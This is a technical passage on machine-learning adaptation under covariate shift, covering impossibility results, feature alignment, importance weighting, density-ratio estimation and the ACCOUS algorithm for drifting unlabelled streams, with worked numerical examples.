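For the second theorem, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues apply the same interleaving to the threshold example with inputs on [0, 1]. Above 0.9, source inputs fall only on odd points of a fine grid and the stream's inputs only on even ones, so either label for the stream's inputs there is consistent with covariate shift. The threshold t = 1 has a joint error of 0.2 if that label is 1, and t = 0.7 has a joint error of 0.1 if it is 0. Narrower intervals make both errors as small as desired. A good model for both distributions exists in either case, but the data do not determine which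 of the two thresholds it is.

These examples are a fair test of covariate shift, although they look contrived because few real labels alternate between neighbouring numbers. The assumption requires only that an identical input keeps its label, and does not restrict the labels of neighbouring inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that when the possible inputs far outnumber the examples, the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with the assumption. They conclude that covariate shift is in a sense irrelevant in this setting. It cannot replace either of the other conditions, and it is redundant when both hold.

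### How the required samples grow with the domain

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that adaptation may fail even without the disjoint supports used in these constructions. Its theorem assumes covariate shift and holds even if every input is at least half as likely in the source data as in the stream, so that the density ratio never exceeds 2. The learner also knows a class with a VC dimension of 1 that contains a perfect model for the stream, so a handful of labelled examples would be enough in ordinary supervised learning.

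Let |X| be the number of possible inputs, s the number of labelled source examples and n the number of unlabelled inputs from the stream. For every finite domain there is a class for which no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

s + n < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|).

If an input consists of 64 yes-or-no attributes and ε and δ are both 0.1, the two samples together need about 3.3 billion examples.

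A simple case that meets these assumptions explains the square root. Suppose that half of the possible inputs have label 1 and half have label 0, without any pattern. Source inputs are uniform over the domain, and the stream's inputs are uniform over one of the two halves, so one of the constant models, "always 0" or "always 1", is perfect for the stream. The learner can find out which only if one of the stream's inputs also appears among its labelled source examples. Each pair of a source example and a stream input matches with probability 1/|X|, so the expected number of matches is sn/|X|. If s + n is below √|X|, the expected number is less than 1/4, and without a match the learner can do little better than guess at random.

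Unlabelled inputs still have some value here. In the simple case, ten source examples would suffice if the stream were long enough for one of them to appear again. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings with nearly matching upper bounds. In these settings the total sample must still be large, but most of it can be unlabelled, and the number of source labels depends only on the VC dimension, as in ordinary learning. They present this as proof that unlabelled data from the new distribution can help.

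The result depends on where the learner's knowledge applies. Ben-David contrasts it with the case in which the learner knows a simple class containing a perfect model for the source data. Under covariate shift, if the density ratio is at most B, then Rₜ(h) ≤ B · R₀(h) for every model. With B = 2, a source error of 1% guarantees an error of at most 2% on the stream, without any unlabelled inputs. The guarantee is weak if some error is unavoidable. With the same B, a source error of 30% gives a bound of 60%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from guessing at random between two labels.

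### Average difficulty instead of the worst case

All of these impossibility results concern the worst case, and a developer may reasonably consider the worst labellings unlikely. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) instead average the error over tasks drawn from a known probability distribution. Each task consists of a source distribution, a stream distribution and a labelling rule shared by both. The learner uses its data to compute how probable each labelling rule is, then predicts for each input the label with the highest total probability across these rules. They prove that no learner has a lower average error.

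If Worlds A and B are equally likely, this rule assigns probability 1 to the correct labels for 3 and 4 and probability 1/2 to each label for 5 and 6, so its expected error is 1/4, as before. If World A is nine times as likely as World B, the rule predicts World A's labels and its expected error falls to 5%, but in World B it is wrong on half of the stream. The lower expected error comes entirely from π, which cannot be verified from the unlabelled inputs.

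Dong and colleagues measure difficulty by U, the average entropy of the best learner's label probabilities on the stream. With k > 2 classes, any learner's expected error given its data is at least (U − 1) / log(k − 1), with logarithms to base 2. For ten classes and U = 2 bits, the error is at least about 32%. For two classes, their bound is U²/4 + e², where e is the error of the best learner. This bound never exceeds e, so it adds nothing for anyone who can already compute e.

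Their examples show that the distance between two distributions can be a poor guide to difficulty. In one, the inputs lie on a circle, and a straight line through its centre separates the two classes. The source inputs cover a quarter of the circle. Opposite points always have opposite labels, so the best learner makes no errors on a stream from the opposite quarter. A stream from an adjacent quarter is closer to the source by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other, but the best learner's average error there is 12.5%.

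In another example, the position of the stream reveals the labelling rule, because π allows each rule to occur only with inputs centred on its own boundary. Unlabelled inputs then identify the rule when the source labels don't, and the best learner again makes no errors. Adapting without labels is possible here in principle, but the link between position and labels is part of π, and a developer who assumed the wrong link would infer the wrong rule from the same inputs.

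### The limits of aligning features

The upper bound also inspired methods that align features between the source data and the stream, such as the domain-adversarial neural network that Cai and colleagues examined. The hope is that if the features match and the source error is small, the error on the stream will be small too. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give a one-dimensional counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*.

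The source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. The stream's inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A model that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either. Let the feature be x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for the stream's inputs. Both features are uniform between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect. But the source input −0.2, which has label 1, and the stream input 1.8, which has label 0, now share the feature value 0.8. The same conflict arises at every value. For any classifier that uses only this feature, the error rates on the source and the stream add up to 1, so one that is perfect on the source data is wrong about every input in the stream.

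Alignment has turned covariate shift into a change in the relation between features and labels. In the upper bound, it reduced d to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1, and the method could detect only the drop in d. Cai and colleagues' experiment with satellite images showed a milder version of this effect.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that alignment conflicts with accuracy when the class frequencies differ. If the alignment is perfect, any classifier must predict each class at the same rate in both periods. When foxes make up 50% of the source images and 80% of the stream, the classifier's error rates on the source and the stream therefore add up to at least 30 percentage points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) estimates the change in class frequencies and reweights the source examples before aligning the features. This correction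 improved three existing methods, especially where the frequencies differed greatly. The paper's guarantees require the features within each class to have the same distribution in both periods. This requirement fails in the counterexample, even though the class frequencies are equal and the aligned features match perfectly.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

Guarantees for adapting without labels require assumptions beyond covariate shift, and we can check some of these more fully than others using unlabelled inputs. According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a consistent method needs either overlap between the input distributions or a known form for the labelling rule.

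**Overlap with a bounded density ratio** removes the two-world problem given unlimited data, because every input in the stream eventually appears with a label in the source data. This assumption can be partly checked with unlabelled inputs. If many of the stream's inputs fall in a region without any source examples, the overlap there is thin at best. Confirming a bound at every input is much harder, and Ben-David notes that learning the pointwise ratio may require unrealistically large samples. The assumption often fails. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes a lack of source coverage as typical of many high-dimensional problems in machine learning.

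A model that may abstain can still have a guarantee when the overlap is incomplete. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, study learners that know a class containing the true labelling rule and may refuse to classify an input. Their algorithm trains a classifier on the source data and groups the inputs by predicted label. Within each group, it trains further classifiers to find and reject inputs that clearly come from the stream and not the source.

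Under the guarantee, the learner keeps errors on the stream below a chosen ε and rejects at most a share ε of source inputs. The share of stream inputs it rejects is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the source and stream distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set. In Worlds A and B this distance is 1/2. A learner that classifies 3 and 4 and rejects 5 and 6 makes no errors, but it leaves half of the stream unclassified.

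Smoothness allows a source label to help predict the labels of nearby inputs, not just identical ones. The version Ben-David describes requires the boundaries between classes to run mostly through regions with few inputs. This assumption, covariate shift and a bounded ratio over small boxes instead of single points together give a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour method, which assigns each new input the label of the closest source example. The expected error is at most twice the lowest possible error, plus a term for inputs near a boundary and a term that shrinks with the number of source examples m as m^(−1/(k+1)), where k is the number of features. With ten features, halving this last term requires 2,048 times as many examples.

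Unlabelled inputs can show whether the stream has sparse regions, but not whether the labels change there. Source labels can show where smoothness fails, but only within the source region.

**Small steps** means that the distribution moves only a little from one round to the next. An operator can check this for the inputs, subject to sampling error, by comparing successive batches. Small steps alone do not reveal the labels. In Worlds A and B, the inputs could move from {1, 2, 3, 4} to {2, 3, 4, 5} and then to {3, 4, 5, 6}, and the label of 5 would still be unknown when it arrived. Small steps help when combined with smoothness, because a model can then give 5 the label of 4, and later give 6 the label of 5. In World A these labels are correct. In World B the boundary lies between 4 and 5, so the model mislabels 5 and then copies the error to 6, even though the inputs move just as slowly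 as in World A.

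## Reweighting the old labelled data

If the stream stays within the support of the source data, the source data already contains the labelled examples needed to adapt, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions, but it requires access to the labelled source data after deployment and unlabelled inputs from the stream to estimate the density ratio.

### Why the weights are correct

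Under covariate shift and with overlapping support, the stream's risk equals a weighted average over the source distribution:

Rₜ(θ) = ∬ ℓ(θ; x, y) pₜ(y | x) pₜ(x) dy dx = ∬ ℓ(θ; x, y) p₀(y | x) pₜ(x) dy dx

= ∬ ℓ(θ; x, y) p₀(y | x) rₜ(x) p₀(x) dy dx = E₀[rₜ(x) ℓ(θ; x, y)].

The first line replaces pₜ(y | x) with p₀(y | x), since the two are equal under covariate shift. The second replaces pₜ(x) with rₜ(x) p₀(x), which requires overlap because it is only possible where p₀(x) is positive. In practice, a developer minimises the average of rₜ(x) ℓ(θ; x, y) over the n source examples.

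In the earlier snow example, the share of snowy images rises from 2% to 40%, so each snowy image has a weight of 20 and every other image about 0.61. Suppose a model mislabels 30% of snowy images and 5% of the others. Its error is 5.5% on the source data and 15% on the stream. The weighted average error on the source data is 0.02 × 20 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.61 × 0.05, which is also 15%.

Without overlap, the weighted average leaves out part of the stream. In Worlds A and B, inputs 3 and 4 have weight 1, inputs 1 and 2 have weight 0, and inputs 5 and 6 never appear in the old data. The true weights therefore average 1/2 instead of 1, so anyone who knew them could detect the gap.

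### Estimating the ratio without the densities

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, report that finding the ratio by estimating both densities and dividing works poorly in practice. Density estimates are unreliable for inputs with many features, and dividing by a small estimate magnifies its error. The ratio can also be much simpler than either density. In the snow example it takes only two values, although the distribution of the images is extremely complicated.

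A classifier that separates source inputs from stream inputs, like the one Cai and colleagues used, can estimate the ratio directly. If the developer trains it on equal numbers of both, and c(x) is the probability it assigns to the stream, then

r̂(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

If the samples differ in size, the developer multiplies this ratio by the number of source inputs and divides by the number of stream inputs. In an equal mixture, 95.2% of the snowy images come from the stream, so the formula gives 0.952/0.048, or 20. The probabilities need to be accurate, especially near 1. A classifier that estimated 97% instead would give each snowy image a weight of 32.

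*Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) also avoids modelling either input distribution, and writes the whole learning problem as a single optimisation. Other methods fit the ratio without a classifier. Kernel mean matching chooses weights so that many functions of the input have the same average over the weighted source data as over the stream. KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reweighted source distribution is from the stream's. Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error of the estimated ratio.

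It may seem impossible to minimise the distance to an unknown ratio, but for squared error the unknown part drops out:

½ E₀[(r̂ − rₜ)²] = ½ E₀[r̂²] − Eₜ[r̂] + a constant.

The cross term E₀[r̂ rₜ] equals Eₜ[r̂], by the same identity that justifies the weights. Both remaining averages can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone. Sugiyama and colleagues generalise this to any Bregman divergence, which measures the gap between a convex function ψ and its tangent. Zhang and colleagues list the choices of ψ that recover the familiar methods.

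| Method | ψ(u) |
|---|---|
| Least-squares fitting, kernel mean matching | (u − 1)² / 2 |
| KLIEP | u log u − u |
| Logistic regression, used as the classifier | u log u − (u + 1) log(u + 1) |

All of these methods assume a reasonably large sample from one fixed stream distribution, so a ratio that changes every round needs a different approach.

### The price in variance

Even with the exact ratio, a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the average. Suppose that the quantity to average is pure noise with variance σ² at every input. An ordinary average of n source examples then has variance σ²/n, and the weighted average has variance σ² E₀[rₜ²]/n. The weighted examples are therefore worth only

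n_eff = n / E₀[rₜ²]

examples drawn from the stream. This is the effective sample size. For real losses it is an approximation, but a useful one. In the snow example E₀[rₜ²] is about 8.4, so 10,000 source images are worth roughly 1,200.

If the source distribution is N(0, 1) and the stream distribution is N(δ, 1), the ratio of stream density to source density is exp(δx − δ²/2), and the mean of its square under the source distribution is exp(δ²).

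| Shift δ | E₀[rₜ²] | Effective size of 10,000 examples | Expected number of source examples above the stream's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,679 | 1,587 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 183 | 228 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 1.2 | 13 |

At δ = 3, about 13 source examples have to represent half of the stream, and their weights are very uneven.

The effective sample size falls quickly as more features shift. If d independent features each shift by δ standard deviations, the expectations multiply to exp(dδ²), and the effective sample size is divided by that factor. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations reduces the effective size of 10,000 examples to about 4,066 with ten features, but to only 1.2 with 100. In the well-specified linear regression discussed earlier, shifting each of 100 features by one standard deviation only doubled the number of source examples needed. Importance weighting would divide the effective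 sample size by exp(100), or about 10⁴³, to correct a problem that this model does not have. Features that do not shift have no effect on the effective sample size, so in the snow example it does not depend on the number of pixels.

A change in spread can be worse than a change in the mean. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), Cortes, Mansour and Mohri show that, for normal distributions, E₀[rₜ²] is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the stream's. In one of their examples, both means are zero, the source's standard deviation is 1 and the stream's is 10. The most extreme of 10,000 source inputs typically lies about 4 from the mean and gets about 2,750 times the weight of one at the centre. About 69% of the stream lies further out. The supports overlap formally, because both densities are positive everywhere, but the source data do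 not cover most of the stream.

Cortes and colleagues also tested importance weighting in a two-dimensional classification experiment. It worked when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the stream's. When it was 0.3 times, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples.

### Clipping and flattening

Developers often reduce the variance by clipping, which replaces every weight above some cap with the cap. For δ = 2, a cap of 10 raises the effective sample size from 183 to about 1,540, after adjusting for the weights no longer averaging 1. But the cap lowers the weight of all inputs above 2.15. These inputs make up 44% of the stream but only 22% of the total weight after clipping, so the model fits a distribution between the source and the stream.

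Flattening raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. For normal distributions with equal variances, the square roots of the weights for a shift of δ are proportional to the weights for a shift of δ/2. With δ = 2, taking the square root raises the effective sample size to 3,679 but fits the model to a shift half as large as the real one.

Cortes and colleagues flattened the weights differently. They sorted the examples by weight, divided them into groups and gave each example its group's average weight. In their experiment with a ratio of 0.75, this method needed fewer examples than the exact weights to reach a low error. Clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it increased the error. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are correct than when they result from estimation error.

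The cap or the power is hard to choose without labels from the stream. A developer can compare settings on held-out source examples, but has to weight those examples too, so the comparison is unreliable when the choice matters most.

### A learning bound with known weights

Cortes and colleagues turn these variances into a guarantee. They assume that the developer knows the ratio exactly, that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that the ratio never exceeds B. For a finite class H, every model h satisfies, with probability at least 1 − η,

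Rₜ(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2B log(|H|/η) / (3n) + √(2 E₀[rₜ²] log(|H|/η) / n),

where R̂(h) is the weighted average loss on the source examples. The class need not contain the true labelling rule, so the bound covers misspecified models. Apart from the term with B, the margin is the usual one for n_eff examples. With 1,000 models, 10,000 source images and η = 0.05, it is about 0.14 in the snow example and 0.045 without any shift.

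A finite B is a strong condition. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) illustrates this with two normal distributions whose means differ by only 0.05 standard deviations. Their ratio has no upper limit, even though 10,000 examples keep an effective size of 9,975. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues prove a second bound that requires only a finite E₀[rₜ²]. Its margin shrinks as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 6.3 times as many examples instead of four.

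They also prove a lower bound for bounded weights. If the class contains a model that is always wrong, and the weights vary enough relative to their maximum, then with some fixed positive probability the weighted loss of at least one model differs from its true risk by at least √((E₀[rₜ²] − 1)/(4n)). The dependence on the squared ratio is therefore not just a weakness of the proof. But this result concerns how accurately weighting estimates the risks of all models, so the model with the lowest weighted loss may still be a good one.

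### Correcting the weights with a pilot model

In practice the ratio is an estimate, and an error in it carries over to the fitted model. A doubly robust correction reduces this effect by using a second estimate, a pilot model f̂₀ trained to predict the label. For squared loss, Lee and Ma analyse the model f that minimises

(1/n₀) Σ r̂(xᵢ) [(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² − (f̂₀(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))²] + (1/nₜ) Σ (f̂₀(x′ⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ))².

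The second sum runs over the nₜ unlabelled stream inputs and treats the pilot's predictions as labels. The first sum runs over the n₀ source examples, which have real labels, and estimates how much this substitution changes the loss. If the ratio is exact, the two terms containing f̂₀ cancel on average, so a poor pilot causes no bias. If the pilot is exact, the expected value of the first sum does not depend on f, so a poor ratio causes no bias either.

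When both are inexact, the bias depends on the product of their errors. Lee and Ma prove that, with high probability, the excess risk is at most of the order of

‖r̂ − rₜ‖ · ‖f̂₀ − f*‖ + 1/√n₀ + 1/√nₜ,

plus terms for the complexity of the model class. Here f* is the true average label given the input, and both norms are root-mean-square errors over source inputs. If each of the two errors shrinks as n^(−1/4), their product shrinks as n^(−1/2), whereas the corresponding bound for plain weighting would still contain a term of order n^(−1/4). This is a finite-sample result, while earlier theory for the method covered only the limit of unlimited data.

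Lee and Ma assume that the labels, the models and both estimates are bounded, and that the model class contains f*. The last assumption limits the practical value of the result, because weighting helps most when the model is misspecified. For well-specified models with d parameters, they also prove a faster bound, proportional to

Tr(J₀ Jₜ⁻¹)/n₀ + d/nₜ

apart from a logarithmic factor. It requires further smoothness conditions and large enough samples, but neither an accurate pilot nor an accurate ratio. However, it also contains the factor (1 + C)², where C is the upper limit on the estimated ratio. With C = 20, this factor is 441. The term d/nₜ is a problem on a stream as well. A model with 100 parameters and a batch of ten inputs gives d/nₜ = 10, which makes the bound empty for labels between −1 and 1.

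### Estimating a ratio without an upper limit

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, address ratios that are both unknown and unbounded. They use kernel methods, which can represent only bounded functions here, so they begin with the relative density ratio

φ(x) = pₜ(x) / ((1 − α) p₀(x) + α pₜ(x)),

where α is between 0 and 1. This ratio never exceeds 1/α. After estimating it, they truncate the estimate and convert it back with rₜ = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ). The truncation is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors near the upper limit. With α = 1/2, a change in φ from 1.98 to 1.99 raises the weight from 99 to 199. The limit on the weights rises with the number of unlabelled inputs, so the bias from truncation eventually disappears.

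Their guarantee assumes that E₀[rₜᵐ] is finite for some m above 2 and that φ is smooth. If ι ≥ 1/2 measures this smoothness, the error of the estimated ratio is at most of the order of N^(−a), where N is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution and

a = (1 − 4/m) · ι / (2ι + 1).

The exponent is positive only for m > 4, so the bound does not show convergence if only lower moments are finite. Normal distributions that differ only in their means satisfy the condition for every m.

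For the final regression model, Liu, Fan and colleagues also assume that the noise rarely takes extreme values and that the true relationship belongs to the kernel's function class. If all moments of the ratio are finite, the model's error then falls at nearly the best possible rate, provided that N is at least of the order of n^(1 + 1/(2ι)), where n is the number of labelled examples. For ι = 1 and n = 10,000, this means about a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, ignoring constants. They argue that unlabelled data are usually easy to obtain, which is true of text from the web. But a stream that delivers ten inputs per round would take 100,000 rounds to supply a million, and the distribution would have to remain unchanged during that time.

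They leave misspecified models to future work. The bounds of Cortes and colleagues allow misspecification but assume the ratio is known. Zhang and colleagues allow misspecification and an estimated ratio but require the ratio to be bounded. None of these results covers a misspecified model with an unknown, unbounded ratio, which is probably common in practice.

### Why the weights can fade in neural networks

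Weighting changes a model only if the model has to accept larger errors on some examples to reduce errors on others. A straight line fitted to x² always faces this trade-off, but a large neural network can often fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested weighting on such networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other.

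The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images that the network labelled as dogs no longer clearly depended on the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed in 78% of cases. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine training runs, but they suggest that the weights mattered little.

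One possible explanation comes from the theory of linear classifiers. Once a classifier separates the training data, scaling up its parameters reduces the usual loss further. The loss of a correctly classified example falls roughly exponentially with its margin, the scaled distance from the boundary, so a weight of 256 has about the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or 5.5. This reduction is fixed while the margins grow without limit, so it matters less and less. In the end, the solution depends only on the positions of the examples closest to the boundary.

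Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty or on when training stops, and neither is obviously connected to the density ratio. The weights may also still have an effect in ordinary use. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to lose their influence, while developers typically stop after three or four.

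Their weights depended on the class, not the input, so the experiments tested label shift directly and covariate shift only by analogy, but the margin-based explanation applies to both. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of the fading, based on margins and on which of the many possible solutions gradient descent tends to reach. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the benefit of weighting over a limited number of training steps depends on how it affects the margin and how well it balances the source and target distributions. Weighting can therefore still help a network, but the correct density ratio alone does not guarantee the correct adjustment.

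Changing the training set had a more lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples of one class, the network's predictions shifted clearly towards the other, and weighting the loss did not undo this. For covariate shift, the corresponding method is rejection sampling, which keeps each source example with probability rₜ(x)/B. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) justifies it theoretically for some settings. In the snow example, a developer with 10,000 images would keep all 200 snowy ones and about 300 of the rest. These 500 images have the right proportions, but 500 is less than half the effective sample size under weighting, and a large network may need many more.

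## Following a moving input distribution: how much of the past to use

Pooling inputs from several rounds gives a density-ratio estimator the large sample it needs, but the older inputs are out of date. A simple calculation shows how the best number of rounds to pool depends on the speed of the drift.

### The best window under steady drift

Suppose one input arrives per round, and the operator uses the last w inputs to estimate some property of the current distribution, such as the share of snowy images. This property changes by v in each round. Sampling noise causes an error of about 1/√w. The oldest inputs are w rounds out of date, so drift adds an error of about vw. With all constants set to one,

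error ≈ 1/√w + vw.

The derivative with respect to w is v − 1/(2w^(3/2)), which is zero at w = (2v)^(−2/3). At that window, noise contributes (2v)^(1/3) and drift half as much, so the total error is 1.5(2v)^(1/3).

| Drift per round, v | Best window (rounds) | Error with the best window | Error with a window of 63 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 0.001 | 63 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
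| 0.0001 | 292 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The error halves only when the stream drifts eight times more slowly. A window that is too long increases the error more than one that is too short by the same factor. At v = 0.001, a window a quarter of the best length gives an error of 0.27, and one four times the best length gives 0.31.

If N inputs arrive per round, the noise falls to 1/√(Nw) and the lowest error becomes 1.5(2v/N)^(1/3). Receiving five inputs per round instead of one therefore reduces the lowest error as much as a drift that is five times slower.

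This calculation is a heuristic because it treats the density ratio, a function of the whole input, as a single number and assumes steady drift. It still gives the same rate as the theorem below.

### How ACCOUS follows the stream

An operator who does not know v cannot calculate the best window. Zhang and colleagues address this with an algorithm called ACCOUS (Adapt to Continuous Covariate shift with Unlabeled Stream). It estimates the density ratio over several time spans at once and uses the incoming inputs to set the weight of each estimate.

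ACCOUS models the ratio as r̂(x) = exp(−θᵀφ(x)), where φ(x) is a vector of features, for instance from a neural network, and θ is a vector of parameters. The loss in round t is

L̂ₜ(θ) = ½ [average of log(1 + exp(−θᵀφ(x))) over the source inputs + average of log(1 + exp(θᵀφ(x))) over the inputs of round t].

This is the logistic loss of a classifier that separates source inputs from stream inputs. The true ratio minimises its expected value, but the observed loss is noisy because a round may contain only one input. Minimising one such round's loss alone would raise the estimated ratio for inputs with similar features. ACCOUS therefore takes a limited step after each round.

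Several base learners take these steps, each on its own interval of the stream. The intervals have lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a new interval of each length begins when the previous one ends. In round 13, for example, four learners are active, on rounds 13, 12–13, 12–15 and 8–15. In round 10,000 there are 14. Each learner starts from scratch and updates its parameters with the online Newton step,

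θ ← θ − γA⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the latest loss, γ is a constant, and A is the identity matrix plus the sum of ggᵀ over the learner's interval so far. If the result is longer than a preset limit S, the algorithm projects it back. Because A grows, the steps get smaller. A learner that has run for a long time therefore averages over many inputs, while a new one reacts quickly.

A meta-learner combines the active learners by taking a weighted average of their parameters. After each round it calculates

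mᵢ = gᵀ(θ̂ − θ̂ᵢ) / (SR)

for every learner i, where θ̂ is the combined parameter vector, g is the gradient at θ̂, and R is the largest length of a feature vector. A positive mᵢ means that a small move from θ̂ towards learner i would have reduced the latest loss. The meta-learner multiplies that learner's score by 1 + εmᵢ, with a step size ε of at most ½ that shrinks over time. If ε stayed at ½, ten rounds with mᵢ = 0.2 would multiply a score by 2.6, and ten rounds with mᵢ = −0.2 would multiply it by 0.35.

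Finally, ACCOUS weights the source examples by the combined ratio and trains the predictor on them. The ratio for round t uses only inputs from earlier rounds, so the model is always at least one round behind.

ACCOUS can compare fast and slow versions of the ratio without labels, because their loss depends only on whether an input came from the source data or the stream. Comparing fast and slow versions of the model by their errors would require labels. Using the ratio to adapt the model therefore relies on the covariate shift assumption that p(y | x) stays fixed, and this loss cannot be used to detect a change in p(y | x).

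### Why it does not need the drift rate

The proof divides the stream in hindsight into intervals within which the distribution moves by at most about 1/√length. This balances noise against drift, as in the window calculation. With a steady drift of 0.001 per round over 10,000 rounds, it gives about 100 intervals of 100 rounds.

These intervals need not coincide with those of the base learners. But scheduled intervals can be joined to cover any stretch of the stream exactly, and the number needed is at most about twice the logarithm of the stretch's length. On each scheduled interval, the meta-learner does almost as well as the base learner that ran there. ACCOUS therefore loses only a roughly constant amount, up to logarithmic factors, on each of the original intervals, without knowing where they begin or how long they are.

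The algorithm needs the limit S in advance, because S determines how large or small the estimated ratio can become. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the right value depends on the size of the shift and is hard to predict. In their experiments they set S to half the number of features. An operator therefore doesn't need to know how fast the stream drifts, but still has to guess how far it will eventually move from the source data.

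### The guarantee

Zhang and colleagues measure the total movement of the stream by

V_T = Σₜ ∫ |pₜ(x) − pₜ₋₁(x)| dx, for t = 2, …, T.

Each term is twice the total variation distance between successive input distributions. They first bound the regret of the ratio estimate, which is its total loss minus that of the true ratio. With N₀ source examples, this regret is with high probability at most of the order of

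max(T^(1/3) V_T^(2/3), 1) + T/N₀,

up to logarithmic factors. The loss grows at least with the square of the error in the ratio, so the average error is at most of the order of the square root of the average regret. In the example with 100 intervals, the first term is about 100. Dividing by 10,000 rounds and taking the square root gives 0.1.

An error in the ratio raises the predictor's risk at most in proportion. The average excess risk, relative to the best model in the class for each round, is therefore at most of the order of

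N₀^(−1/2) + max(T^(−1/3) V_T^(1/3), T^(−1/2)),

again up to logarithmic factors. For a steady drift, V_T is about vT, so T^(−1/3) V_T^(1/3) is v^(1/3), as in the heuristic. The heuristic also explains the T^(−1/2) term. If V_T is below ½T^(−1/2), the best window is longer than the whole stream, so the operator should use every input, and the error is about 1/√T.

A longer stream does not necessarily reduce this bound. If the drift continues at the same speed, the v^(1/3) term does not change. The N₀^(−1/2) term depends only on the labelled source data, and with 10,000 labelled examples it is on the order of 0.01 however many unlabelled inputs arrive.

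### What the theorem assumes

The theorem allows a misspecified predictor, but its other conditions are more restrictive.

Covariate shift must hold exactly in every round, since the bound has no term for a change in p(y | x). The ratio must also have a finite upper limit, and the operator must keep the source data because ACCOUS retrains on it every round.

The true ratio must have the form exp(−θᵀφ(x)) in every round. In the snow example, this holds if the features include a constant and an indicator of snow. It also holds for normal distributions that differ only in their means, with a constant and x as features. Zhang and colleagues leave richer models of the ratio, such as neural networks, to future work because they rely on the theory of online convex optimisation, which requires a convex loss.

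The proof also requires that the true parameters lie strictly inside the limit S, that no combination of features is redundant on the source data, and that each batch is a fresh sample from the current distribution. Consecutive video frames don't meet the last condition.

The constants are too large for the bound to predict an actual error rate. They include β = exp(SR), the largest ratio that the model can represent. One of the image datasets has 512 features, so S is 256. Even if no feature vector were longer than 1 (R = 1), β would be about 10¹¹¹. The theorem is still useful for showing how the error depends on the length and speed of the stream.

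### Would labels improve the rate?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the rate would hardly improve even if the correct labels arrived after each prediction. They cite Besbes et al., who showed that in this easier problem, with general convex losses, the worst-case average excess risk of any gradient-based algorithm is at least of order (V/T)^(1/3). Here V is the sum over rounds of the largest change in any model's risk.

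The two bounds have the same exponents, although they measure the stream's movement differently. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a distribution that changes only once, for which V_T is constant and both bounds are of order T^(−1/3).

That example is weaker evidence than it seems. The lower bound applies to the hardest stream with a given total movement, and a stream with a single abrupt change is easier. Their analysis of individual intervals implies that ACCOUS loses only a logarithmic amount on each of the two stationary stretches. Its average error, apart from the source-data term, is then of order T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, this is 0.01 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.05 for T^(−1/3).

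Labels can also improve the rate if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it rises at least quadratically around its minimum. Zhang and colleagues mention an algorithm for this case whose average excess risk is on the order of (V/T)^(1/2), although it requires the value of V. With V/T = 0.001, this is about 0.03 instead of 0.1. They leave a precise lower bound for their own problem to future work, so the claim that labels would hardly help with general convex losses is plausible but not proved.

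Labels from the stream would let an algorithm measure its own loss. Its guarantee would then not need to assume covariate shift, and the size of the source dataset would no longer limit its accuracy, whether or not the labels improved the rate.

### Experiments with ACCOUS

Zhang and colleagues tested ACCOUS on streams of 10,000 rounds that mix two fixed distributions in changing proportions. The proportion changes linearly over the whole stream, follows a sine or square wave, or flips at random. They compared ACCOUS with a frozen model, methods that use only the current batch, and a single Newton learner that uses the entire history.

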